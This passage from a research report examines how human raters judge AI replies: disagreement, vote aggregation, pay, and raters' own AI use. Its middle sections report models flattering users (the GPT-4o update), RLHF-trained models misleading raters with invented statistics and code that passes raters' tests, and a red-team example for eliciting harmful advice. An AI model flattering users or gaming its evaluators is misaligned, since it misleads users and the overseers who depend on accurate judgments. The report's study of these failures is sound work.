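Raters who disagree may have made a mistake, read vague instructions differently or hold different values. Oesterling and colleagues tried to separate these causes in the DICES data without asking raters to explain their labels. They fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels, for example that a reply is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They compared these rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

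Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe when the user had written something harmful, although Aroyo and colleagues had asked them to judge the chatbot's reply. Better training could correct this.

Detailed definitions don't prevent such errors. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people applied long written definitions to conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They disagreed on about 4% of cases for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime. Some raters put a conversation under a neighboring category, such as financial harm, instead of judging each category separately.

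In other cases, the DICES instructions were ambiguous. Some raters thought a chatbot should refuse or correct a harmful statement and considered it unsafe to change the subject. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts accepted both kinds of reply, but the policy did not clearly cover them. A developer can remove the ambiguity by writing a rule, though the rule will favor one side's values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to distinguish unclear instructions from different values.

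Disagreement about helpfulness can also be a matter of taste. Hwang and colleagues' experts weighed the same qualities differently. One expert's rankings mostly followed a report's relevance and completeness, while another's depended more on its citations. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. For some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over every available answer, and instructions could not settle which metaphor a rater should like.

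One way to detect error is to ask the same person again. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had experts score business proposals a second time after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. All the reported shares are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been very few proposals. The researchers point out that an expert can change a score for good reasons. If each person gives the same answers again after a developer has clarified the instructions, but people still disagree with one another, the disagreement probably reflects their values.

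Quality checks can mistake sincere opinions for careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. But someone who sincerely thinks a chatbot's words are never unsafe would also give the same label every time. The checks removed 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women, so they changed the mix of raters as well as the quality of the work.

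### Majority votes or the full spread

Majority voting works well against random error. If each rater independently picks the better reply 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five about 90%. Voting also produces one label per pair, the format most training methods use.

Taking the majority label also hides consistent minority views. If 30% of raters find a reply harmful, a large panel's majority will almost always call it safe. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some identifiable kinds of reply unsafe when the overall majority did not. A model trained only on majority labels would not learn about those objections. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group objects. This keeps minorities from being outvoted, but it can only increase the number of unsafe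 labels, and training on them risks making a model refuse more harmless requests.

Leaving out disputed cases would have made the models in *DisaBench* look safer. Among the replies on which both raters agreed, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed cases and judged 57 of them (40%) harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

Researchers can instead report how many people chose each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of raters who prefer each answer, rather than a single winner, for training. But a fraction based on MultiPref's four raters is very rough, and 25 raters per pair, as in Jiang and colleagues' study, cost 25 times as much as one.

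Majority voting and counting every vote can rank models differently. Suppose 55% of raters prefer model A's reply on 60 prompts, and 90% prefer model B's reply on another 40. With a large panel, majority voting gives A 60 wins out of 100. But A gets only 37% of all votes, so B wins when every vote is counted. The results differ because majority voting counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

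Even when majority voting leaves the order of the models unchanged, it exaggerates the gaps between them, and larger panels exaggerate them more. If 60% of raters prefer model A on every prompt, A leads by 70 Elo points when each vote is counted separately. The majority of three raters would favor A on 65% of prompts, a lead of about 106 points. With 25 raters, the majority would favor A on 85% of prompts, a lead of about 300 points.

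Anthropic's early tests avoided this because each comparison came from one worker, so the win rate was a simple count of individual choices. But collecting only one choice per comparison also hides how much workers disagree. A 60% win rate could mean that workers split 60 to 40 on every prompt, or that they all prefer A on 60% of prompts and B on the rest. The developer would need to consider differences in taste in the first case and fix its model's responses to specific prompts in the second. Showing a sample of the comparisons to a second worker would show which is closer to the truth, because two workers would agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

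## What sways raters' choices

Raters can agree and all be wrong if a reply's tone or length affects them in the same way. To find such errors, researchers change one feature of a reply, or the conditions in which raters judge it, and see whether the judgments change.

Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with broken web links, an early sign of the problem. Bai and colleagues also found that a preference model trained on these workers' choices scored a wrong answer far above an honest one. The user had asked for help understanding US presidential elections. In the honest reply, the assistant admitted not knowing and suggested a Google search. The wrong reply was fluent and detailed, but it gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270.

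This was the preference model's worst mistake on a set of examples where it picked the better reply 86% of the time. The researchers wrote both replies themselves, while the model had learned only from text produced by language models, so the example was probably unlike its training data. Still, in each of its three most confident mistakes, the model preferred a misleading reply that sounded thorough to an admission of ignorance. A rater who doesn't know how many electors there are could easily make the same choice, because only the misleading reply looks useful.

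### Confident replies with factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They first had crowdworkers on Prolific judge 900 texts, most of them written by language models, including news summaries and how-to guides. One group marked ten kinds of error, and another scored each text overall from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so a guess could score higher than "I don't know".

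The researchers then gave five models hidden instructions to write in a particular way, such as authoritatively or cautiously. Workers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 replies, and the researchers checked 300 of them. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to workers | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
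| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught at most 9% of the faulty authoritative replies, compared with 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 replies in each style and knew what they were testing. But the workers rated many more replies, and they marked errors three times as often in the cautious replies as in the authoritative ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious replies.

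Hosking and colleagues told these workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. At £0.60 per pair of replies, the typical worker earned more than £13 an hour, which means a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time workers had to look for seven kinds of error in two replies, so few could have looked up many facts.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict the workers' choices.

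All else being equal, a single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although workers also favored truthful replies. An increase from 50% to 56% equals 42 Elo points, but only in comparisons where one reply matches the user's beliefs better than the other. If two models differed in this way in a fifth of comparisons, the win rate would change by about one percentage point.

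GPT-4's labels may be wrong, and a statistical association can't prove that agreement caused the choices. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that red angers bulls. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user and explained why.

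Workers tended to prefer replies that corrected a misconception over replies that agreed with it, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing reply over a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the preference model chose the agreeing reply for 95% of all the misconceptions.

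The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues picked each one from 4,096 drafts. But the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had less reason to want agreement than a real user would. Some of the "hardest" misconceptions are also debatable, such as the claim that learning music helps a person think, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be true. A worker who chose the agreeing reply in such a case may not have been fooled.

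In later experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people judged replies in their own conversations. They rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The results were the same in live and imagined conversations.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Asking raters which reply is more useful could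 therefore favor a different model than asking which conversation they would like to continue.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the effect is smaller and less uniform in existing preference data. It examined three datasets, including Anthropic's and Chatbot Arena's, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent reward for flattery may come from raters favoring replies that agree with users who are right.

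People respond differently to different kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links excitement in a model's replies to positive perceptions, but finds no such link for obsequiousness. Raters told to penalize flattery might therefore penalize obsequious replies but overlook excited ones.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

If raters miss certain errors, a model trained to win their approval could learn to make those errors more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF. They hired 35 people on Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers to questions about a long passage, giving them the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each computer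 program and could run their own tests.

The researchers used 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgments. They trained the question-answering model with either a preference model built for that task or one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval, percentage points | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
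|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific preference model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preference model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after RLHF, but the models' accuracy barely changed. Most raters judged less accurately after the models' RLHF training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since the raters of answers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's work.

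After RLHF, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read. In one case, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program written by the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of them, but its error was easier to find.

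Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

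The programming reward was especially easy to exploit. In a pilot, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a model rewarded for passing two simple tests was trained to pass almost exactly the checks the students would run.

The objections concern the models' training and mostly don't affect the finding that raters had trouble judging answers. Even before RLHF, raters misjudged more than 40% of the answers about the passages, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The study is therefore good evidence that careful people with a short time limit often miss errors, but much weaker evidence that standard RLHF makes the problem worse. Raters also judged one answer at a time, so the study doesn't show how often they would have picked the wrong reply from a pair.

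### Length and formatting

A longer reply can contain more useful detail, so a preference for length is not necessarily a bias. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer replies higher scores until repetition became a problem. Researchers who want to separate the effects of length and quality need to change one while keeping the other as constant as possible.

*JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to judge legal work, does this with 300 extra comparisons. The researchers regenerated the lower-quality output in each pair so that the longer output became the shorter one. Their model assumes that extra length helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the better output's win rate, this gives

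log-odds when the better output is longer = q + l
log-odds when the better output is shorter = q − l,

where q is the effect of quality and l is the effect of length. Suppose the better output wins 75% of comparisons when it is longer and 57% when it is shorter. Then q is 0.69 and l is 0.41. Without a difference in length, the better output would win about 67% of the time. Between two equally good outputs, the longer one would win about 60% of the time.

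The evidence on formatting is more limited. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people compared 30 pairs in which one reply had headings, bullets and bold type and the other was plain prose. One person chose the formatted version 14 times and the prose 16 times, while four of the five AI judges tested chose the formatted version almost every time. With only 30 pairs, the study could have missed a moderate human preference. The researchers acknowledge that formatting may have made some replies easier to read.

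Some superficial cues may have little effect on careful raters. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three computer science graduate students compared 250 pairs of answers for each of four cues, including appeals to authority and popularity. The main text was identical within each pair. None of the cues changed the students' average ratings by more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This result is a poor guide to how a large crowd would choose, because it comes from three graduate students scoring specific qualities such as factual consistency.

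### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

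One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The company believes that users' ratings, which can favor agreeable replies, probably amplified the problem. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings.

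OpenAI's tests gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. A larger trial would have measured users' preference more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the behavior was good for them.

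Users choose when to give a reply a thumbs rating, whereas a developer running a paid preference test can ask raters to judge every reply in a sample. Users also usually see only one version of the reply and have no instructions about what to reward. Unlike the contractors in Project Lily, they have a personal stake in any praise the reply contains.

Unlike most crowdworkers, users may later discover that a model's advice was wrong. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a model trained on thumbs ratings can earn approval by avoiding disagreement as well as by avoiding mistakes.

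### Which remedies help

More time would probably help raters find factual errors, but these studies didn't test this directly. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. The questions were answerable, since people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers. The researchers suggest studying how the results change with more or less capable raters, but measuring the benefit of time would require giving similar raters different time limits.

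Raters in that experiment approved many wrong answers even though they had the source passage and earned $3 for a correct judgment, twice the pay for an incorrect one. Sometimes the model quoted the passage selectively, which made a wrong answer look well supported. Hosking and colleagues' workers could search the web and also missed most of the errors. Neither experiment included a comparison group without references, so these results don't show that references are useless.

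Asking raters separately about accuracy has mixed results. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters' overall scores tracked errors more closely when they had to check for errors first. This may partly reflect raters being consistent, since the same people marked the errors and gave the scores.

Asking workers separate questions about a reply doesn't guarantee that they judge each quality separately. When researchers showed workers a reply to the wrong prompt, the workers rated it as less factual, even though they had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. A poor first impression seems to have affected their answers to the more specific questions.

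Longer checklists can make judgments worse. In *JudgmentBench*, people identified differences in quality better by choosing between two outputs than by scoring them against a list of criteria. Choosing took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring took 4.7. The outputs were legal work with known differences in quality, so a short question about one checkable fact could still be useful in other settings.

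A developer can instead correct for style after collecting the choices, as some public leaderboards do. The usual method adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + b(x_A − x_B),

where s is a model's strength, x is the length or amount of formatting in its reply, and b is the effect of that feature on choices. The corrected ranking uses only s.

Correcting ratings for style works only if style affects choices without improving the reply. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French public voting site, found that models with higher ratings also used more bold type, lists and headings, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was still 0.46 after the ratings were corrected for style. Good models may format more because clear structure improves an answer, or models that format more may rate higher because voters like formatting. Researchers can't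 tell which from the votes alone, so the correction could remove part of a model's real advantage. The researchers say that separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content the same.

Two corrections to training reduced the problem. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the conversation before the preference model scored the replies, and it then selected less sycophantic ones. Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of predicted approval, which improved accuracy and meant that the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The second method needs questions with known answers, so it can't replace human judgment on open-ended requests.

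Other remedies in these sources are still proposals. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained, well-motivated raters. Wen and colleagues suggest that AI models could help raters by criticizing answers or writing tests, but point out that most research on such aids hasn't tested them on actively misleading errors. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and delay releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when trials with users look good. Its post gives no evidence of how well these plans work.

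### Effects over long conversations

A short task can show which reply someone prefers now, but not whether they would still prefer it after acting on the advice. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT‑4o update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A single flattering reply may be pleasant and harmless, but someone who consults the same model about a relationship every day for a month could hear the same reassurance dozens of times. They might then talk to other people less or become more certain of a mistaken view.

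Short tests could also overstate the lasting appeal of confidence and flattery. Users may tire of constant praise, or stop trusting a confident model after a few of its answers turn out to be wrong, but a rater who spends two minutes with a reply has no time to do either.

A model that praises every draft might win a preference test without improving the drafts. To find out whether people benefit from the models they prefer, researchers would need to assign people to different models for weeks and measure outcomes as well as preferences. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) takes a step in this direction. It examines people's opinions after they discuss policy with an AI model, and the quality of their writing after they revise it with the model's feedback.

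## Rater effort and the use of AI by raters

Anthropic said in 2023 that raters' creativity, motivation and ability to spot flaws were likely to affect their judgments. The experiments with persuasive answers showed that even careful people miss flaws. Unmotivated raters cause different errors, because they may click without reading or ask another AI model which reply is better.

Effort matters most in red teaming. A worker who bluntly asks for help robbing a bank will probably get two refusals, which give no evidence about which model is safer. Bai and colleagues messaged their select workers on Slack to suggest subtler openings, such as thanking the model for yesterday's advice on robbing a bank and asking for a few more tips. However, the larger pool of workers did most of the red teaming.

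Suppose model A gives a harmful reply to 10% of skilled attacks and model B to 30%, independently of each other, while weak attacks never work. If every attack is skilled, only B's reply is harmful in 27% of comparisons and only A's in 7%. If workers choose at random when both replies or neither are harmful, they pick B as more harmful 60% of the time. If half the attacks are weak, they pick B only 55% of the time, and the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to detect the difference.

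Workers can avoid this distortion by using the middle buttons when neither reply is worse. Among the comparisons where only one model fails, B is worse 79% of the time, regardless of how many attacks are weak. But someone who puts little effort into an attack may not bother to use the middle buttons, and the developer pays for the wasted comparisons either way. Weak attacks also make both models look safer than they are if the developer counts successful attacks.

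### Random, reversed and AI-made choices

If a share s of choices is random and the true win rate is p, the measured win rate is

(1 − s)p + s/2.

If the true win rate is 60% but raters choose at random in 30% of comparisons, the developer measures a win rate of 57%. When a share s of choices is random, the measured margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − s, so the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², which is about two in this case.

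A deliberately reversed choice does twice as much damage as a random one, because a random choice is still right half the time. Reversing 10% of choices has the same effect as making 20% of them random.

Neither kind of error changes which of two models wins on average, unless workers reverse more than half their choices. Copying an AI's choices can change the winner. If a share a of choices comes from an AI that picks model A with probability q, the measured win rate is

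(1 − a)p + aq.

| Choices, when people truly prefer A 60% of the time | Measured win rate for A | A's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 70 |
| 10% reversed | 58% | 56 |
| 30% random | 57% | 49 |
| 30% copied from an AI that picks A 20% of the time | 48% | −14 |

In the last row, more data would only make the developer more confident that B is better. An AI that picked A about 60% of the time wouldn't distort the win rate, but a developer can't assume that its workers' AI tools would choose as people do. Many AI judges strongly favor formatted replies, for example, and would raise the win rate of whichever model uses more headings and bullets.

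*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's answers on a different labeling task. The researchers hired 410 people to label excerpts from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. These workers often adopted the suggestions and felt more confident, but they were no faster. The model appeared more accurate when tested against their labels than against labels made without suggestions. Since the researchers supplied the suggestions, the experiment can't show how many workers would have asked an AI themselves.

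Random votes can change individual models' ranks on a long leaderboard because many models have nearly equal scores. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) replaced 10% of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and tracked three of the 64 models. One rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. That two models moved in opposite directions suggests chance rather than a consistent bias. The results are compatible with Oyarhoseini and colleagues' finding that random changes barely affect the overall order.

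### How often crowdworkers use AI

Anthropic collected its early preference data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few workers had an AI model to consult, but this soon changed. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a program to tell human summaries from AI ones and estimated that workers had used AI for 33–46% of the 46 summaries. With so few summaries, the true share could be from 20% to 61%.

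*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study on Prolific, found AI use in about a third of 168 summaries. In a follow-up experiment with 720 people, asking workers directly not to use AI and showing the abstract they were summarizing as an image, so they could not copy it, cut estimated use from about 28% to 16%. Only 11 of the 31 workers identified by the strictest signs of AI use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's website, admitted using it.

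The choice of platform can matter more than any of these measures. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants, although participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98% for past work. The main sign was that a participant had copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere.

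About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person. The figure comes from a platform in its last year and is a poor guide to the vetted contractors that AI developers now use. The figure for Prolific may be too low, since it comes from 50 people and one short survey. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites work by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero in which about a third of Prolific participants in summer 2024 reported using AI for open-ended answers.

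These studies measured AI use in writing, but workers in a preference test click on the reply they prefer. Pasting two long replies into a chatbot takes longer than clicking at random, so a worker who only wants to save time has little reason to do it. Xu and Malkin found some sign of this. Their survey included an easy multiple-choice question about a paragraph, and all three AI models they tried answered it correctly. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the other participants. The researchers think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

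If preference tests follow the same pattern, a worker might use an AI to write the messages or explanations but personally choose replies at random. Those random choices would weaken the result without biasing it towards the replies the AI would choose. Workers have more reason to copy an AI's choice when they earn a bonus for correct answers or have to justify a choice in writing.

### Contractors dismissed for using AI

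Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI's contractors are also tempted to use AI. He spoke to three contractors working on various projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One had used it because "I just needed a little boost," and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

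Two of the three worked through Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. Their doubt is reasonable if the work is spread evenly. One person reversing every choice would lower a 60% win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points among 300 raters, but by one point among 20.

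Cox's report is good evidence that all these things happen, but interviews with four anonymous people can't show how common they are. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained. One interviewee said reviewers had caught "tons" of people using AI, which is an impression rather than a count. The interviews also can't show how many AI users go undetected or how many honest people lose their jobs.

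### Pay and time pressure

Payment per task rewards workers for rushing. At 60 cents per comparison, someone who spends three minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and someone who spends one minute earns $36. An hourly worker earns the same at either speed but has less reason to finish promptly.

Bai and colleagues saw signs of rushing among their Mechanical Turk workers, who were about half of the select group but usually made 80–85% of its comparisons in a week, or four to six times as many per person as the other workers. This difference doesn't measure how much they rushed, because they also chose to do more work. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and it often gave Mechanical Turk workers bonuses when technical problems delayed them.

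Later accounts describe stronger pressure. The news site bianet interviewed a communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, about a contract for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. Under such a rule, a worker who spends one more minute checking a fact can lose the whole fee.

Victoria said the grading criteria kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. The number of workers on the project tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks. Someone in that position has good reason to finish quickly and claim the next task before others do. But this is one person's account, and bianet doesn't name the lab.

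A survey suggests that such complaints are common among US data workers. For its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America union worked with the advocacy group TechEquity to survey 160 workers and interview 15. More than half of the workers who receive an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

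The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter of workers also spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of those surveyed were paid for waiting. Eight unpaid hours would bring the median worker's pay below $12 an hour. The respondents may not be typical, since people with grievances have more reason to answer a union's survey. Respondents also did many kinds of data work besides comparing replies. The survey measured workers' opinions of the time limits, not the accuracy of their work.

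### Checking raters' work

The simplest way to catch random clicking is to include comparisons that have an obvious answer. This is difficult in live conversations because every worker sees different replies, but a developer could occasionally pair a good model with a deliberately weak one. Suppose careful workers prefer the good model 90% of the time. In ten such comparisons, a careful worker has a 93% chance of picking it at least eight times, while someone clicking at random has about a 5% chance. Someone who always picks the worse reply would almost never do so.

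A worker who copies an AI's choices will usually pass a check in which one reply is obviously better, because an AI can recognize the better reply too. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw AI suggestions failed comprehension questions about as often as workers who did not, even though the suggestions changed their other answers.

Checks may also need to detect AI agents that complete a whole task in a web browser, including the clicks. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) shows that information built into a survey's web page can help agents get past attention checks. Xu and Malkin found no sign that their participants had used such agents in 2025. When they tested three agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, so an explicit question about AI use is worth including.

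A developer can also show a worker the same pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped. A worker who clicks at random will choose inconsistently about half the time. But careful workers can also change their minds about two similar replies, and a worker who copies an AI's choice both times may look unusually reliable.

Completion time is a poor check for AI use, though it is a good one for clicking without reading. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

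Comparing workers with one another is an imperfect way to check their effort, because careful workers can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students judge answers to open-ended questions, with unlimited time and the chance to ask for clarification. The students still agreed very little, which supports Anthropic's decision not to filter its workers by agreement. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models instead, since people who disagree about single replies tend to agree more about which model is better, but this requires many choices from each person.

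Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that also accounts for AI use. The developer has AI models label the same items and checks whether workers' answers agree with one another more than the AI labels would predict. If two workers agree only because both copied an AI, their answers get little credit. The method suits multiple-choice work, where there is no writing to examine, but it needs several people to judge the same items. A test with one worker per conversation would have to be redesigned to use it.

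Asking workers to explain their choices gives reviewers something to read and may discourage careless clicking, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. But workers are known to use AI for this kind of writing, and blocking copy and paste doesn't fully prevent it. When Xu and Malkin tried blocking it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

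Raters paid by the hour have less reason to rush. If hourly pay reduced random choices from 30% to 10%, each comparison would be worth about 65% more, so a developer could pay up to that much more for it and be no worse off. It is unknown whether hourly pay has that large an effect. Anthropic's good experience with Upwork doesn't settle the question, because the two platforms also attracted different people.

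### Mistaken dismissals

People who look for AI-written text sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI writing. Xu and Malkin had two researchers read the survey answers without relying on the copy-and-paste records. They suspected six people whose records did not suggest AI use and accepted the answers of 11 whose records did. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so the records may have been wrong in some of these cases.

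Cox obtained an instruction document for reviewers on OpenAI projects that calls AI detection tools "not reliable" and forbids reviewers to use them. It tells them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, but a fluent, experienced writer could show all three.

The document also tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect a contractor of using AI, because contractors could then hide it better. This makes sense as a way to catch cheats, but an honest contractor can't rebut evidence they haven't seen.

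When few workers use AI, many of those flagged by even a fairly accurate check are honest. Suppose 80 of 1,000 workers use AI, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 64 AI users and 46 honest workers, so about 42% of those flagged would be honest. Requiring a second check of the same accuracy would leave about 51 AI users and two honest workers, as long as the two checks made unrelated mistakes. Two reviewers who both treat the same punctuation as a sign of AI would make related mistakes.

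Some researchers already penalize crowdworkers for suspected AI use on uncertain evidence. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed AI use. Of these, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and seven withheld payment. Only five had used automated detection tools, and many relied on their own sense of what AI writing looks like.

A developer can correct for random clicking without identifying which workers do it. If workers miss 15% of two-option questions with an obvious answer, and careful workers never miss them, then about 30% of choices are random, because a random click is right half the time. Those random choices contribute 15 percentage points to the measured win rate, so a measured rate of 57% implies a rate of (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 60%, among careful choices. This correction doesn't work when workers copy an AI's choices, because those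 choices pass the checks and shift the result in an unknown direction.

Another option is to discard suspicious answers but still pay for them. Xu and Malkin paid every participant regardless of suspicion, so anyone wrongly suspected lost no money. This is affordable in a survey of 250 people at $1.25 or $2.50 each. A developer that did the same with a permanent workforce would keep paying for unusable work, and workers who used AI would have little reason to stop.

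## Raters' exposure to harmful output

Workers in a harmlessness test have to read harmful text, because their task is to provoke it and continue the conversation from the worse of two replies. Better pay and closer checks can make workers more careful, but they don't remove this exposure. If each reply independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, a worker who reads two has a 36% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Continuing from the worse reply probably raises that chance at the next turn.

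More precise results require more exposure. A developer needs about 4,900 comparisons to tell a 52% win rate from an even split, so workers have to read about 9,800 replies to prompts meant to provoke harmful output.

### How Anthropic protected its workers

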